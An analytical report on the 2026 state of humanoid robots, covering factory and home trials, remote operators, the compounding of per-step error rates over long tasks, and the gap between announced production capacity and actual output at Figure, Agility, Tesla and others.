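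The best results come from narrow factory jobs. Nexithon Technologies cites an eight-hour trial in which PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. The robot also shortened the cycle for a seat-belt component from 18 seconds to 12.9. With no errors in 2,283 attempts, the true error rate is probably below about one in 760. That is impressive, but a single shift doesn't show how often the robot breaks down over months or how well it would do a different job.

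Robots from another Chinese company, Aitu, separate pieces of fabric for sewing. According to the state news agency Xinhua, they succeed in 97% of attempts, and the company expects them to pay for themselves in 18 months. A robot with that success rate can evidently be worth buying if its mistakes are easy to fix, as they may be when it picks up two pieces of cloth instead of one.

### Homes and remote operators

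For robots in homes, the main difficulty is finding out who controls them. 1X sells its NEO humanoid for $20,000. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), a Russian news report from October, describes NEO as controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Salvador reports that NEO comes with basic autonomy and that owners can schedule remote help from an expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. 1X does not appear to have published how many homes have a NEO or how much of the work its operators do.

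Better hands alone won't remove the need for operators. NEO's new hands can sense touch and control how hard they grip, but Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that the robot still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. Onboard inference also doesn't help with the tasks a remote operator performs.

Publicity videos rarely make any of this clear. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) examined ten videos from humanoid makers in October. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing the robot acting autonomously, one was partly labelled, and five had no label. The tenth, from 1X, had no captions to check. An unlabelled video is poor evidence that the robot was acting autonomously, though it doesn't prove that someone was steering.

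Sunday's Memo robot has the most informative record of human help, which took up 0.2% of its working time. That could mean one seven-second correction every hour or one two-minute rescue every 17 hours, which would make for quite different products. The trial also covered only laundry, a job Sunday had chosen and trained the robot for.

Figure's own home tests covered more kinds of work and were much less successful. In September it reported results for Helix 2.5, a newer version of its robot model, in 30 homes where the robots had received no training. The robots had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, and an attempt counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. They succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a version of the model trained without Figure's collection of human-behaviour videos. Salvador notes that Figure kept the task-specific data and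 other training conditions the same, so the videos probably caused most of the improvement.

That collection is growing fast. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock*, reports that Figure receives 81 minutes of training data every second. At that rate it would collect about 816,000 hours a week, roughly 80 times as much as Generalist AI reported a year earlier. Some of that data may not be useful for training.

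### Why 99% is not enough

A robot that rarely makes a mistake can still fail often at long tasks. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, and the task has n steps that must all go right, then

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

If each step has a 99% chance of success, a 20-step task succeeds 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. A robot that did such a task once a day would fail more than once a week on average. The table also shows the chance of completing 240 steps without a failure, which is about as many cycles as Figure 02 averaged in a ten-hour shift.

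| Success per step | 20 steps without a failure | 240 steps without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | Less than 0.1% |
| 99% | 82% | 9% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 89% |

One of Figure's two main targets at BMW was therefore much harder to meet than the other. A robot that loaded exactly 99% of cycles correctly would make at least one mistake in about ten out of eleven shifts. To work without human intervention, it would have to be far more accurate or correct most of its own mistakes.

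The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely and that the robot can't recover. Recovery helps a lot. If a robot with a 99% success rate on each step notices and fixes half its mistakes, its effective rate is 99.5%, and it finishes the 20-step task 90% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, if the household tasks had 20 equally difficult steps, Helix 2.5's improvement from 9% to 56% would mean the success rate per step rose from about 89% to about 97%. A moderate improvement at each step can thus turn a robot that almost always fails into one that succeeds about half the time. Going from 56% to 99% would require cutting the error rate per step from about 3% to 0.05%, nearly a sixtyfold reduction.

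### Targets and what followed

Robot makers have often announced production capacity long before they needed it. Figure's factory can build 12,000 robots a year, but Koetsier reported in November that the company had just completed its 1,000th Figure 03. At full capacity, the factory would build 1,000 robots in a month. Agility's factory in Oregon could eventually build 10,000 robots a year. The company has built about ten units of its next model, Digit 5.

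Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, is also taking longer to reach customers than its production announcement might suggest. *На заводе BMW трудоустроили человекоподобных роботов* (Сергеев, 2026) reported in June that Tesla had confirmed the start of series production at its plant in Fremont, California, and linked to a January report. In December, HumanoidMegaHub reported that Tesla was still converting a plant in Fremont for Optimus and that the robot would ship in 2027.

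Agility's biggest order is not guaranteed. The company cites more than $300 million in commitments for Digit 5, all from a three-year contract with one customer for 1,000 robots. Nexithon Technologies notes that the contract depends on Agility meeting milestones and that the customer is a related party, meaning it has other ties to Agility. The price works out to $100,000 per robot per year, or $50 an hour at 2,000 hours of work a year, which is more than many warehouse workers cost. Agility hopes a nine-minute recharge will let Digit 5 work more than 20 hours a day, which would lower the price to about $14 an hour if the customer has enough work for it.

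Current forecasts assume much faster growth. Figure expects to raise production from 12,000 to 100,000 robots a year within four years, which would require growth of about 70% a year. If actual output is nearer 1,000, it would have to more than triple every year. Agility aims to have Digit in up to 25 facilities by the end of 2027. GXO has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots over four years, starting in late 2027. A letter of intent is weaker than an order, and GXO already has agreements with two other robot makers, so it has not committed to any one design.

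The forecast of rapid growth in shipments has been more accurate. Fang expected China to ship about three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. If the fourth quarter matches the third, worldwide shipments for 2026 will reach about 54,000, or 2.7 times Zhou's estimate of installations in 2025. Forecasts of robot sales may therefore prove more accurate than forecasts of how much work the robots will do.

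Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, has made the most ambitious claims about the robots' abilities. In November he described a new model as "baby AGI", according to Koetsier, and he has since promised robots that can work for hours in unfamiliar homes. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) reports that his claims face fresh scrutiny. The 56% success rate in September suggests that robots are not close to doing hours of unsupervised housework, although Adcock's claim concerns a newer model. Kelleher's more cautious forecast deserves more weight because GXO pays for the robots and knows how much work they save. These deployments do less to settle Brooks's doubts about dexterity, because carrying totes requires little of it.

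### What held each deployment back

The table lists the most likely obstacle in each case. Where a company has not named an obstacle, the one listed is a judgement based on its published record.

| Deployment | Number of robots | Human help | Where the model runs | Most likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Hardware faults |
| Figure 03 at BMW | Not stated | Not stated | On the robot | Reliability not yet established |
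| Digit at GXO | 3 | Not stated | Safety decisions on the robot, the rest not stated | Safety rules and cost |
| NEO in homes | Not stated | Remote operators | Not stated, and operators work remotely | Reliability |
| Memo in homes | In 20 households | 0.2% of working time | On the robot since July 2026 | Wi-Fi jitter, before the move |
| Helix 2.5 in homes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Training data and reliability |

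Memo is the only one of these robots whose developer, Sunday, moved the model onboard to fix a known cause of failure, but Sunday has not published success rates from before and after the move. Figure built Helix to run onboard from the start, so there is no remote version to compare it with. If Helix 2.5 also runs onboard, fast local computing was not enough to make it reliable in homes, since the version without human videos failed in 91% of attempts there.

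At least one company uses a model that would be hard to run on a robot. In December, Amazon was using a 62-billion-parameter model on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub. At 16 bits, the model's weights would take up 124 GB, almost all of a Jetson Thor's memory, and reading them once would take about 450 milliseconds. Amazon must therefore run the model on more powerful computers, compress it heavily or use only part of it for each action.

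For Digit, a better onboard computer could matter more for safety than for skill. The robots have so far worked in enclosures that keep people out, which limits the jobs they can do. *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Agility expects upcoming versions to work alongside people. Digit 5 will have to detect people nearby and then avoid them, stop or sit down. Agility plans to put Nvidia's IGX Thor computer in its robots and keep safety decisions onboard, so that a lost connection cannot prevent Digit from stopping. If safety inspectors and customers accept the system, Digit could leave its enclosure and do work such as unloading pallets in shared parts of a warehouse. Agility expects the first customers to receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.
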